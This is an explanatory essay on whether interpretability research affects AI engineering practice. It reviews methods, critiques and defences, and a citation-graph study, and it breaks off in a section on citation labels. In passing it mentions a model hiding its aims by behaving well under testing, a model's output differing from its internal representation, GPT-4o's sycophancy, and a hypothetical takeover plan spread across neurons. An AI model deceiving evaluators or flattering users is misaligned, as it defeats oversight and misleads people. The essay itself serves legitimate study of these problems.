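# Does Interpretability Research Change How AI Systems Are Built? The Criticism and How to Test It

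## The criticism and the terms it uses

Interpretability research is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how AI models work and why they behave as they do. A modern model stores what it learns from data in millions or billions of numerical weights, which nobody can read as rules. Engineers can therefore see that a model's answer is wrong without knowing what inside the model caused the error. Researchers hope that good explanations will make models safer and easier to correct. The field has grown quickly. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) reports 90 interpretability papers in 2020 and 160 in 2023 at two leading conferences on natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language).

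Mosbach and colleagues report the criticism that interpretability research often lacks actionable insights, especially about how to improve models, and therefore has little impact on the design of new ones. But a lack of actionable insights is only one possible reason for low impact. A finding might also fail to reach engineers because nobody tried what it suggested, because an easier method worked as well, or because the people who could have used it had no access to the model's internals. A study that rules out one of these reasons may not rule out the others.

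How much work the criticism covers depends on the definition. Mosbach and colleagues define interpretability and analysis research as all papers that aim at a deeper understanding of the behaviour or inner workings of language systems, including papers that only map a model's weaknesses from the outside. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, define an interpretability method as any process that lets people characterise a system's computations in terms they understand, and their survey covers only methods that look inside the network. The broad definition suits a question about influence, since a finding about behaviour can change a training set just as a finding about neurons can. But it also includes successes that are no evidence for analysing networks neuron by neuron, the kind of work that Räuker and colleagues criticise. For example, a paper showing that models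 handle negation poorly may well lead someone to collect new training data, without showing that neuron-level analysis is useful.

Engineering practice means the choices people make about a system's data, architecture, training, weights, evaluation, monitoring or release.

### The main methods, on one example

Suppose a retailer uses a language model to sort customer reviews into positive and negative, and the model keeps labeling satisfied customers' reviews as negative, such as "Kettle arrived cracked, money back the same day, will buy here again." The engineers suspect that any mention of a refund causes the negative label, but so far their only evidence is the wrong outputs.

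While the model processes a review, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Activations change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. A researcher can record the activations for a few thousand reviews and use them to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activations at one layer. The simplest probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and checks whether it exceeds a threshold. If a probe halfway through the model can distinguish satisfied customers from dissatisfied ones, even on reviews that the model gets wrong, then the information is present at that layer and something later in the model fails to use it, although the probe cannot show what.

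With a probe, the researcher has to choose the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder removes that requirement. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite a list of activations *h* as a sum of a few features from a large learned set:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction, each *f* is the strength of the corresponding feature on the current word, and nearly all the *f*s are zero at any one time. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is active and guess at its meaning. For example, one feature might be active whenever a customer writes about getting money back. Researchers study features instead of single neurons because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things at once, and Räuker and colleagues warn that interpretations of such neurons are more likely to be wrong or incomplete.

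So far the evidence is correlational. The refund feature is active on the misclassified reviews, but it might have no effect on the label. A causal intervention tests this by changing something inside the model and observing the output. The researcher can set the refund feature to zero and run the review again, or replace some activations with those from the same review without the refund phrase. If the label turns positive, the feature contributes to the error. Räuker and colleagues consider this step from correlation to cause the main benefit of such tests, but they add that the effect of changing a neuron can depend on the context and on which other neurons the researcher changes at the same time.

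Several interventions together may reveal a circuit, a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. In the retailer's model, one component might copy the refund phrase to the end of the review, where a later group of neurons converts it into a negative verdict.

Engineers can also use the same knowledge to change the model. Steering alters activations while the model runs, for instance by replacing every review's activations *h* with *h* − α*d*, where *d* is the refund direction and α sets the size of the change. Model editing instead changes selected weights, which makes the correction permanent without full retraining. With either technique, the engineers would have to check that the model's other behavior hasn't changed.

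### How the complaint developed

The criticism is about a decade old and has changed over time. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that researchers used "interpretability" to mean several different things and gave sometimes conflicting motives for it. He asked that papers offering after-the-fact explanations state an objective and show that the explanation achieves it. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) added that researchers kept citing the needs of doctors and other users, but few had asked those users what they wanted.

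In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) objected that researchers largely judged interpretability on the principle "you'll know it when you see it". They sorted better evidence into three grades: experiments with real users on real tasks, experiments with people on simplified tasks, and formal proxies that involve no people.

By 2022 the criticism was mainly about usefulness to engineers. Räuker and colleagues reviewed more than 300 works, called the status quo "largely unproductive", and urged researchers to put more effort into diagnostics, debugging and benchmarks. Stephen Casper, one of that survey's authors, took this criticism further in a series of forum posts that began in February 2023 with *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (scasper, 2023). *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026)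 cites him for the argument that weak evaluation holds back practical tools.

Different critics have objected to unclear aims, poor measurement and a shortage of usable tools. Readers can easily mistake an answer to one of these objections for an answer to all of them.

### Four complaints and what would answer them

Tracing a single finding from the researcher to the engineer helps identify where it can fail to affect how AI systems are built.

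An interpretability finding can go unused from the start if it points to no action. For example, a paper might report that the fourteenth layer of a retailer's model represents refunds, and end there. To defend such a finding, someone has to name a decision that it bears on. That decision can appear in the paper or in later work by someone else, since years can pass before anybody sees a use for a finding. In one of the few available figures, Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were marked insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. Counting a paper when only one reviewer was dissatisfied raises the figure. But people who submit to such a workshop presumably have some action in mind, so the share in the field at large could well be higher.

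Other papers name an action, but nobody carries it out. The paper on the retailer's model ends with the suggestion that developers could suppress the refund feature to reduce errors. This complaint can be answered only by an experiment in which someone suppresses the feature, then measures how many new reviews the model still mislabels and whether its accuracy on the rest has dropped. A formal proxy, such as the number of features an explanation uses, is not an adequate substitute because the retailer doesn't care about that number. Orgad and colleagues attribute the shortage of such experiments to incentives, since peer reviewers accept papers for new methods alone and may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering.

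If the experiment succeeds and the errors fall by half, the retailer might have got the same result by adding a sentence to the model's instructions, saying that a refund does not make a customer unhappy, or by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further) on a few hundred corrected labels. The complaint is then that the interpretability method does no better than a simpler one. A comparison on the same model and the same reviews, with similar effort spent on each method, would answer it. Orgad and colleagues call it "grading on a curve" when researchers compare interpretability methods only with one another.

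Even if fine-tuning proves to be a better remedy than steering, the finding may still have been useful, because the engineers may have used it to choose which reviews to relabel for the fine-tuning. To test that, one would compare fine-tuning by engineers who know about the refund feature with fine-tuning by engineers who have only the list of errors.

Finally, a method can beat the alternatives and still go unused. Orgad and colleagues note that users need a deep knowledge of model internals and specialised software, and that most methods require direct access to weights and activations, which the owners of proprietary models rarely give to outsiders. A retailer that rents a model through an interface that returns only text, for example, cannot use steering, however well it works. Evidence of adoption has to come from code, release documents, or engineers' accounts of what they changed and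 why. Whether a method is adopted is weak evidence of its quality, since good methods go unused for lack of access and teams sometimes adopt a method because it is fashionable.

These criticisms require different evidence and have different remedies. If papers name no action, researchers can write them differently. If the actions go untested, someone has to fund experiments. If the method performs worse than a prompt, engineers should use the prompt, because better software for the method won't help.

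### What "actionable" means

Orgad and colleagues give the most careful definition of "actionable", the central term in the criticism. They call a piece of interpretability work actionable if it produces insights about an AI model that inform or guide actions toward goals outside interpretability. Insights include findings about how a model processes its inputs, explanations of internal mechanisms, and methods that clarify behaviour. Actions are decisions that people would not have made without those insights.

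That last condition is counterfactual, meaning that it depends on what would have happened without the insight. This makes the definition much stricter than it first appears. If the retailer's engineers would have collected more refund reviews anyway after seeing the wrong labels, then discovering a refund feature changed nothing, even if their report cites it as the reason. The condition is also hard to check, because nobody can observe what the engineers would have done without knowing about the feature.

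In another respect, the definition is wider than a question about engineering requires. It covers a clinician who overrides a model's diagnosis after seeing an explanation, or a regulator who enforces a rule. These actions may be important, but they do not change the system itself.

Orgad and colleagues measure actionability on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely a work specifies what to do, from a vague remark that the results "could inform safety research" to exact instructions for carrying out the action. Validation is how strong the evidence is that the action is useful, from an untested guess to a systematic evaluation with results that matter outside the field.

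Their examples show that work can score high on one scale and low on the other. They place a 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues low on both. It described certain layers of a language model as a memory that matches keys to stored values, but recommended no specific action. They rate work such as that of King and colleagues, who applied sparse autoencoders to geophysical models in 2025, high on concreteness but low on validation. It proposes a definite use, checking scientific models so that people can trust their predictions, but nobody has yet shown that this succeeds. They place the 2022 model editing work of Meng and colleagues high on both, because it used the idea of layers as memories to change facts stored in a model's weights and tested the result. A score given to the 2021 paper when it appeared would have missed this later use of its idea by different authors.

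*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), a companion post by the same researchers, rates most existing work low on both scales. This criticism comes from people who work in the field and want it to succeed.

The two scales closely match the first half of the criticism. A low concreteness score means the work names no clear action, and a low validation score means nobody has shown the action to be useful. Neither scale measures whether a simpler method would have done as well, which Orgad and colleagues test separately, or whether anyone outside the research team adopted the result. A paper can therefore score high on both scales without changing engineering practice.

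The counterfactual condition is hard to keep to, even in the paper that proposes the definition. One of the paper's examples of a deployment decision is a system by Chen and colleagues that sends easy questions to cheaper models. The system matched GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at up to 98% lower cost. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that the system relies on a separate scoring function and does not use interpretability techniques directly.

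## Arguments for and against expecting practical payoff

Critics and defenders of interpretability research disagree less about its record than about its prospects. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) defends the field but concedes that he still has no success story from AI safety to cite. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and one of the field's most prominent supporters, also admits a gap between abstract theory and practical value. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he expects that gap to close, though whether it does depends largely on why it exists.

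### Other routes to the same ends

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that developers should aim at interpretability. Her paper *Against Interpretability*, which Pederferri summarises in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, starts from the premise that the concept is neither intuitively clear nor easy to implement. She adds that people mostly want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as fairness or privacy. If other tools can also achieve those goals, developers should pursue the goals directly and use whatever works. On this view, an explanation of the errors is worth having for the retailer with the mislabelled refund reviews only if it is the easiest way to get correct labels.

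Doshi-Velez and Kim had already described a situation that this argument doesn't cover. They trace the need for interpretability to incompleteness, meaning that nobody can state the goal fully enough to optimise for it or test it. They distinguish this from uncertainty that engineers can quantify and reason about, such as uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position. A bank that wants a fair loan classifier faces incompleteness because it can write rules for the groups it thinks of but may miss a bias that nobody considered beforehand. Word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) picked up a gender bias of this kind, which researchers noticed only afterwards.

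This reply shows that developers need some open-ended way to look for faults, but not that they need to look inside the model, since a varied enough set of test inputs might expose the same bias. Amodei's example of deception is harder for Krishnan to answer. A model that hides its aims will presumably behave well under testing, and Amodei compares relying on its behaviour to asking someone whether he is a terrorist.

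Krishnan's argument rests on the empirical premise that other tools find and fix the faults people care about. The public record mostly supports her so far. Potts describes the case of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem in its behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the late stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, none of this required identifying circuits inside the model. But users can see sycophancy, so a fair test of the premise would use faults that the model conceals, and compare investigators with and without access to its internals.

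### How the field judges its methods

Stephen Casper makes a more hopeful criticism in his *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. He thinks the field produces few competitive tools because researchers don't test their methods on engineering tasks. If the image that most excites a neuron looks like a dog, he counts that as only a hypothesis that the neuron detects dogs. Researchers who accept such images as results will get better at producing suggestive images. Casper counts a stronger response to photographs of dogs as weak evidence, and he is satisfied when removing the neuron stops the network from recognising dogs without making it worse at anything else.

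To check his impression, Casper looked up the papers with "interpretability" in the title at NeurIPS 2021, one of the largest machine learning conferences. He found four and judged that none tested its method in a way an engineer would find convincing. Because the sample was so small and he was the only judge, this illustrates the complaint but is weak evidence for it.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, thinks the field can measure its progress. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) describes two kinds of test. In one, researchers explain when a feature is active, replace the model's real activations with the values the explanation predicts, and measure how much worse the model performs. In the other, they disable everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. Gao says every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions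 of these tests, which leaves a lot of room to improve.

Such tests would address part of the complaint by detecting false explanations, but they don't measure whether a true explanation helps with a task, which is what Casper wants to know.

Casper's argument also has a gap. Weak tests may have led to weak tools, but the reverse could be true, since researchers whose methods lose to ordinary ones have an incentive to choose easier tests. Either explanation fits the literature he criticizes. If Casper is right, interpretability methods should gain on prompting and fine-tuning in the years after researchers adopt engineering tasks as benchmarks. If the methods simply can't compete, better benchmarks will measure the gap more precisely, but the methods will keep losing.

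### Whether a short explanation exists

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott give a reason to expect that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model into neurons and circuits, can't compete. They class AI models with weather systems and brains as complex systems, whose overall behaviour comes from a vast number of weak interactions. Researchers don't study such systems by tracking their smallest parts, they argue, since meteorologists don't follow single molecules and psychologists don't add up neurons.

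They then compare an advanced model's weights, which take up terabytes, with an explanation that a person can hold in mind, which takes up perhaps a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. The explanation is at least a billion times smaller. They argue that if such a short description captured what the model does, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. If it captures only the main patterns, it leaves out the rare cases that no simple rule covers, which is often where the danger lies.

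Potts replies that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Researchers can read and change every number in a network, so they can run experiments on it that no biologist could run on a cell. But this access doesn't make the explanation of how a network works any shorter, so Potts's argument helps less than it seems to.

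A better reply is that engineers seldom need to explain the whole model. The retailer wants to know why refund reviews come out negative, and a paragraph might be enough for that even if no paragraph could explain everything. Guaranteeing an answer is harder. One commenter on Gao's post points out that to answer even one question about a model perfectly, a person has to show that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates the answer, which again requires accounting for all the detail. The size argument is therefore strong against certifying that a model has no dangerous mechanism, but much weaker against diagnosing a fault that somebody has already seen, which engineers do a lot.

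Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the record, which they sum up as "roughly nonexistent" returns. Their examples differ in how much they prove:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision. A 2020 paper found that the output of one such method barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. A map that looks the same for a scrambled model can't be explaining the trained one.
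- In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most excited a neuron in the language model BERT. With a different dataset the pattern vanished.
- A 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, did find components involved in a specific task. The work took months, and the components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

The saliency result counts against one family of methods. The BERT result is a warning about hasty interpretation, which more data can correct. Only the Chinchilla study comes close to supporting the claim about complexity, because the researchers' findings were real but partial and took a lot of work to obtain. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves recommend one kind of work on model internals, representation engineering, which reads and alters patterns of activity across many neurons at once. They credit it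 with making models more honest and harder to attack. On a broad definition, that is interpretability research too, so their argument is about which level of description will produce useful results.

### Are neurons more legible than researchers thought?

Much of the pessimism about neurons comes from the observation that many of them respond to several unrelated things. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argues in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that the field, himself included, misread that evidence.

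Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), he now thinks the neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped contour. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. He calls this pattern recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron extends from one original concept to others, and the last may look unrelated to the first. One language neuron responds to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself".

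In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. The *Hindustan Times* reports that, with modern AI tools, he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. For Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model, he estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity) have one main function. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and the Qwen audit preliminary.

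The doubt about the 70% figure concerns what counts as one meaning. With 500 randomly chosen neurons, the sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of his examples still mix concepts. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praises the work but warns against treating it as a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%. The two figures come from different models, and an observer who may describe a neuron as "pointed things, with offshoots" will succeed more often than one who has to say "cats".

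Gao's first test would help settle this. Someone could take Cammarata's descriptions, use them to predict each neuron's activity on text he never looked at, and run the model on the predicted values. If performance barely drops, the descriptions cover most of what the neurons do. The BERT episode is a reason to use a very different dataset for the check.

Suppose he passes. Nanda still doubts that a list of legible parts guarantees a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. This is the complexity argument applied to combinations of neurons instead of single ones, and the percentages don't answer it. The percentages matter more for diagnosis. If most neurons have one main function, an engineer with a specific fault can find the neurons that might be responsible much faster, perhaps without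 first training a sparse autoencoder.

### Scale instead of understanding

Some sceptics don't care whether models are interpretable. Potts describes the view that AI is an engineering discipline that advances through results, so for now trying things takes fewer resources than stopping to develop theories. He links this view to the Bitter Lesson, Rich Sutton's claim that scaling simple systems always works better than building specialised systems around human knowledge. If changes inspired by interpretability are specialised in this way, larger models will make them obsolete.

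Potts denies that they have to be specialised. His example is positional encodings, the signals that mark each word's position in a text for a transformer (the architecture behind most language models). Early versions assigned a signal to each absolute position. Researchers studied what the models had learned, saw the limits of that scheme, and designed others that helped make very long inputs possible. Potts thinks more computing power for the old scheme would not have been enough.

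He has a point that a discovery about a model can make scaling easier. But he calls this work interpretability "in a broad sense", and elsewhere he holds that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. If any careful look at a model counts as interpretability, it is hard to imagine an improvement that would be evidence against his claim. To test the claim, someone would have to identify the analysis, show that its main aim was to explain the model, and ask whether the designers would have made the same change without it.

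Orgad and colleagues list failures that persist or get worse as models grow: hallucinations (confident false statements), biases, vulnerability to adversarial inputs, and the loss of old skills when a model learns new ones. They infer that these failures are fundamental to the way people currently build models, and that interpretability can help by identifying their causes. The list is a fair objection to the idea that scale alone is enough. It doesn't show that interpretability is the solution, since new training data or a different training objective might fix the failures without anyone understanding the mechanism. A record of which remedy worked for each failure, and how its developers arrived at it, would help settle the question.

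### Betting on later usefulness

The defenders' arguments are mostly about the future. David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab at Northeastern University, wrote *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) in response to Nanda's call for a "pragmatic" field that works on specific problems. Bau tells the story of Venetian glass. Around 1600, the craftsmen of Murano ground fine glass into spectacles, which was pragmatic and enormously valuable work. In 1609, Galileo used Murano glass to improve the new Dutch spyglass and showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away, and the senators doubled his salary. He then pointed the instrument at the sky, which had no such practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

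Orgad and colleagues cite Bau for the claim that nobody can yet predict which techniques will lead to actionable insights. The claim is plausible, but Bau's story about Galileo does not support it well. The useful products in the story, spectacles and the naval spyglass, came before Galileo's curiosity, and his curiosity led to astronomy. Bau says that researchers should pursue questions such as what thinking is even if there is no practical reason to answer them. A reader objected that Galileo was hardly idle, since he hoped to shed light on the great debates of his day, and Bau agreed and revised the passage.

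Potts gives examples that better fit the claim about later usefulness, such as number theory, which seemed irrelevant until modern encryption. But such lists include only research that proved useful. To estimate the odds, someone would have to pick findings from a given year without knowing what became of them, follow them all forward, and count how many proved useful. Without such an estimate, the argument can justify any line of research for any length of time.

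Amodei says that many of the risks of AI come from opacity, and that models with the combined abilities of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He would bet strongly that within five to ten years of April 2025 interpretability will be an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models. Anthropic aims for it to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

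Most of this shows why people need interpretability, which isn't evidence that anyone can achieve it. Amodei relies on recent progress to argue that it is feasible. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the features found may be 3% or less of the total. He also expects interpretability to give Anthropic a commercial advantage, so he is not a disinterested forecaster. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that his comparison to an MRI scan favours their coarser approach, because a real MRI shows blood flow by region and can't follow a thought from neuron to neuron.

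Gao wants to go further than Amodei's scan and understand networks fully. He compares current practice to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives fragmentary and misleading information, while a proper debugger exposes many wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that future systems will probably differ a lot from present ones, and that a developer who knows why a safety measure works can better judge whether it will keep working.

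Gao's evidence is the size of the circuits. In 2022 researchers explained one simple language behaviour with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, or more than 1,500 channels in total. Gao's group now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the group trained new, sparse models from scratch, whereas the 2022 circuit came from an existing model. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that the technique will extend to existing models. If it doesn't, developers would have to build their products from sparse models to use the technique, and would want to know how much capability they would lose.

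### Faults of the findings and faults of their surroundings

Orgad and colleagues, who believe practical payoff is achievable, attribute the shortage of results to barriers that reinforce one another. Researchers have little incentive to demonstrate practical value, so their methods go without serious testing. Few people then deploy the methods, which leaves researchers with little feedback. Some of these barriers would disappear if institutions changed, but others are defects in the findings themselves.

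Oversimplified setups are a defect in the findings themselves, so no change in publishing habits would make the existing results apply to real use. Many studies examine how a small language model predicts a single next word, although people use language models to write whole passages. If a researcher found the refund circuit using a thousand reviews made from one template, the retailer has little reason to expect the same circuit to account for real, rambling reviews.

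Closed weights can keep outsiders from using even a sound finding. Orgad and colleagues note that this is awkward for interpretability, because many people justify the field by the dangers of the most powerful models, which are often closed.

Some of the technical complexity arises because engineers outside the field lack expertise, which better software and training could make up for. But when a method takes experts months for each task, as in the Chinchilla study, the difficulty comes from the method itself.

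Orgad and colleagues point out that new methods in mainstream machine learning have to show gains on established benchmarks, while interpretability researchers face no comparable pressure. If they are right that this difference in incentives is a main cause of the field's limited practical payoff, then venues that reward demonstrated gains should soon attract interpretability methods that beat the ordinary alternatives.

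Large AI companies can help separate these explanations because their staff have the weights, the expertise and a commercial reason to improve the product. If findings go unused there too, closed weights and missing skills can't be the explanation. Google DeepMind's decision in 2025 to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority is one such case, and it suggests that the problem is the method. If the companies used findings that outsiders did not, that would suggest the problem is access.

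### What counts as payoff

Even with complete data, people would disagree about whether the research had paid off. Orgad and colleagues report that some researchers accept only safety as a goal. Others regard gains in performance as a "dual use" problem, because a finding that makes models more capable may also speed up development of the systems they worry about. Orgad and colleagues count improvements in both safety and performance. Potts advises the field to diversify away from safety and have more successes in improving models.

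Induction heads are components that continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it earlier in the text. Orgad and colleagues say that the discovery of these heads directly influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. If they are right, Potts would count this as a success, those who worry about dual use might see it as a harm, and someone who counts only safety would give it little weight.

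Critics can call interpretability research both useless and harmful, but they have to say which findings each complaint applies to, because a method that nobody in industry uses can hardly be speeding up industry. Orgad and colleagues cite Segerie among the writers who raise the dual-use problem. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Segerie also says that he has never seen anybody in industry use GradCAM, a tool that highlights the pixels behind an image model's decision, though he admits that he is going by feeling.

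Bau's list of aims is even broader. It includes an adversarial aim, to detect when a model's output differs from what it internally represents, and a scientific one, to learn what thinking and meaning are. He considers a third aim most important, which is to increase what humans understand in a world full of capable AI. His example is work by Lisa Schut and colleagues, who, according to Orgad and colleagues, extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero that can be taught to grandmasters. By that standard, the project paid off without anyone changing AlphaZero. Krishnan's argument does not apply here, because she assumes that people want interpretability as a means to something else, while Bau wants the understanding itself.

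No experiment can decide between these aims, but some of the disagreement over dual use is empirical, because it depends on how often a finding improves safety without also raising capability. Researchers can measure safety and capability before and after a change. A method that removes a model's knowledge of weapons without changing its other scores should raise no dual-use concern. The concern fully applies to a new architecture that learns faster from the same data, because it raises capability.

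## What citation networks show

Researchers in other fields who use an interpretability finding normally cite the paper it came from, so Mosbach and colleagues mapped the citations around natural language processing (NLP) to see who draws on interpretability research and how heavily. They found that researchers in other subfields cite this work often, but the citations are much weaker evidence that those researchers built anything differently as a result.

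### How the researchers built the graph

In a citation graph, each paper is a point and each citation is a link from one paper to another. Mosbach and colleagues started with the papers published between 2018 and 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences. Authors submit to a track, or subject category, and since 2020 both conferences have had one for interpretability and analysis. Track names changed, so the researchers merged them into 27 tracks. The interpretability track is the sixth largest, with 477 papers, or about 7% of the papers they counted by track.

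They then used Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic literature, to find the papers that each paper cites and the papers that cite it. The resulting graph has 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations. Only 9,248 of the papers come from ACL and EMNLP, but every citation is to or from one of them. If a NeurIPS paper cites an ACL paper, for example, the graph includes the NeurIPS paper but not its citations of other NeurIPS papers.

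Papers from outside the two conferences have no track, so Mosbach and colleagues trained a classifier to predict one from the title and abstract. Many tracks were too hard to predict, so they kept eleven, including interpretability, and put the rest under "other". On test papers, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.61, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision (the share of papers given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of papers deserving a label that get it). They consider 0.61 reasonable because many papers would fit several tracks.

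The graph mainly depends on separating interpretability papers from all others, and the classifier did better at that. It identified 82 of the 105 interpretability papers suggested by survey respondents (78.1%). Two of the researchers also labelled 556 papers by hand, and the classifier's labels matched theirs on 488 (87.8%). On these 556 papers, its precision was 1.0 and its recall was 0.42, meaning that it never mislabelled another paper as interpretability research but missed more than half of the interpretability papers.

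If the classifier misses an interpretability paper, that paper's citations of other interpretability work count as outside interest. Such misses inflate the result that outsiders cite interpretability papers, although Mosbach and colleagues infer that their positive results are conservative. The perfect precision is also weaker evidence of the classifier's accuracy than it appears. Most of the 556 papers were presumably in the sample because the classifier had already labelled them as something else, which left few that it could have wrongly labelled as interpretability.

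Fortunately, the researchers repeated the count using only ACL and EMNLP papers, whose tracks they knew.

### Where the citations come from

In this smaller set, 846 of the 2,283 citations of interpretability papers (37.1%) come from other interpretability papers, and the remaining 62.9% come from other tracks. Most citations of interpretability papers in the full graph also come from outside interpretability.

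A small track should get most of its citations from outside, though. If researchers picked their references at random, a track with 7% of the papers would get about 93% of its citations from elsewhere. Researchers in every subfield cite their own colleagues more than chance would predict, so the fair comparison is with other tracks, and interpretability is roughly in the middle of them. This is enough to reject the idea that interpretability researchers write only for one another, but it gives no reason to think they reach outsiders better than a typical NLP subfield does.

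The share of references that go to interpretability papers also varies a lot between tracks. It is 11.2% of the 723 references in the track on large language models, but only 1.3% of the 1,828 references in the track on sentiment analysis, the task of sorting reviews into positive and negative. The higher figure is encouraging because critics say the field fails to reach people who build language models, but the sample is small, with only about 80 references to interpretability papers.

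### The Citation Success Index

Total citation counts can mislead because a few famous papers receive most of the citations. Mosbach and colleagues instead use the Citation Success Index, the probability that a random paper from one group has more citations than a random paper from another. They compare only papers from the same year, so older papers have no advantage.

Suppose three interpretability papers have 0, 4 and 10 citations, and three translation papers have 1, 3 and 5. Pairing each interpretability paper with each translation paper gives nine pairs. The interpretability paper with no citations has fewer than all three translation papers. The paper with 4 has more than two of them, and the paper with 10 has more than all three. The interpretability paper has more citations in five of the nine pairs, so the index for interpretability is 5/9, or about 56%. If the paper with 10 citations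 had 1,000, the group's average would rise from under 5 to about 335, but the index would still be 5/9.

The index comes from Milojević, Radicchi and Bar-Ilan (2016), in *Citation success index*, who designed it to compare journals. They count a tie as half a win:

S = P(A has more citations than B) + ½ P(A and B have the same number)

If the best translation paper had 4 citations instead of 5, interpretability would have five wins and one tie. A tie counts as half a win for each group, so interpretability would score 5.5/9 (61%) and translation 3.5/9 (39%), which add up to 100%. If ties counted for nothing, the scores would add up to only 89%, and even two identical groups could each score below 50%.

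Ties matter here because many recent papers have few citations or none. Mosbach and colleagues don't say how they handled ties. If they ignored them, all their scores are slightly too low, and any interpretability score already above 50% would be higher under the correct rule.

A random interpretability paper often has a more than 50% chance of having more citations than a random paper from another track. In 2023, only the tracks on ethics and large language models did better than interpretability in this comparison. Against a random machine translation paper, the chance was 57.1%.

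Interpretability's lead over translation is real but ordinary compared with other results from the index. Milojević and colleagues found that *Nature* scores 56% against *Science*, and that a journal scores about 70% against one whose papers get half as many citations on average. Chacón, Silva and Amancio (2020), in *Comparing the impact of subfields in scientific journals*, applied the index to subfields of physics. In *Physical Review B*, the more successful of two subfields typically scored 55–57%, though in a few cases the score was close to 85%.

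Even a very large lead would show only that people cite the papers. Milojević and colleagues give the example of a 2008 article in a crystallography journal that received 6,890 citations in 2010. It reviewed software that crystallographers had used since 1976 without having an article to cite. For more than thirty years, citation counts did not capture how much researchers depended on the software. They would also miss interpretability tools that people use without citing a paper.

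### Betweenness centrality

A paper could collect all its citations from one neighbouring subfield. To find out whether interpretability papers connect NLP more widely, Mosbach and colleagues calculated their betweenness centrality. For every pair of other papers *s* and *t*, one finds the shortest chains of citations that link them and asks what share of those chains runs through a given paper *v*. The centrality of *v* is the sum over all pairs:

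BC(v) = Σ (shortest chains from s to t through v) / (all shortest chains from s to t)

Suppose a translation paper and a dialogue paper both cite a paper on probes and have no other connection. If the direction of citations is ignored, the shortest chain between them runs through the probing paper, which gets one point for this pair. If both papers also cite the same dataset, there are two equally short chains, and the probing paper and the dataset get half a point each. Researchers usually divide each paper's total by the number of pairs, which gives a very small number in a large graph.

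The study's best evidence that interpretability papers link different parts of NLP is their centrality. Among ACL and EMNLP papers since 2020, interpretability papers have a median centrality of 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, second only to the track on large language models, at 1.95 × 10⁻⁷. In some tracks the median is zero. The correlation between centrality and citation count is only 0.328, so the two measure partly different things.

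Mosbach and colleagues add that more information passes through central papers, but this is a metaphor. In the example, the translation and dialogue researchers may have learned nothing from each other. The probing paper would be equally central whether both groups mentioned it in a single introductory sentence or redesigned their models because of it. A paper also becomes more central by citing other papers. Interpretability researchers often examine other people's models, datasets and methods, so they have reason to cite widely even if nobody acts on what they find.

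### What the citation labels mean

Semantic Scholar uses two classifiers to label each citation. One predicts the citation's intent, which can be background, use of a method or comparison of results. The other predicts whether the citation is "highly influential", meaning important to the citing paper, based on clues such as how often and where that paper mentions the earlier work. Both classifiers work from text, without input from the citing authors.

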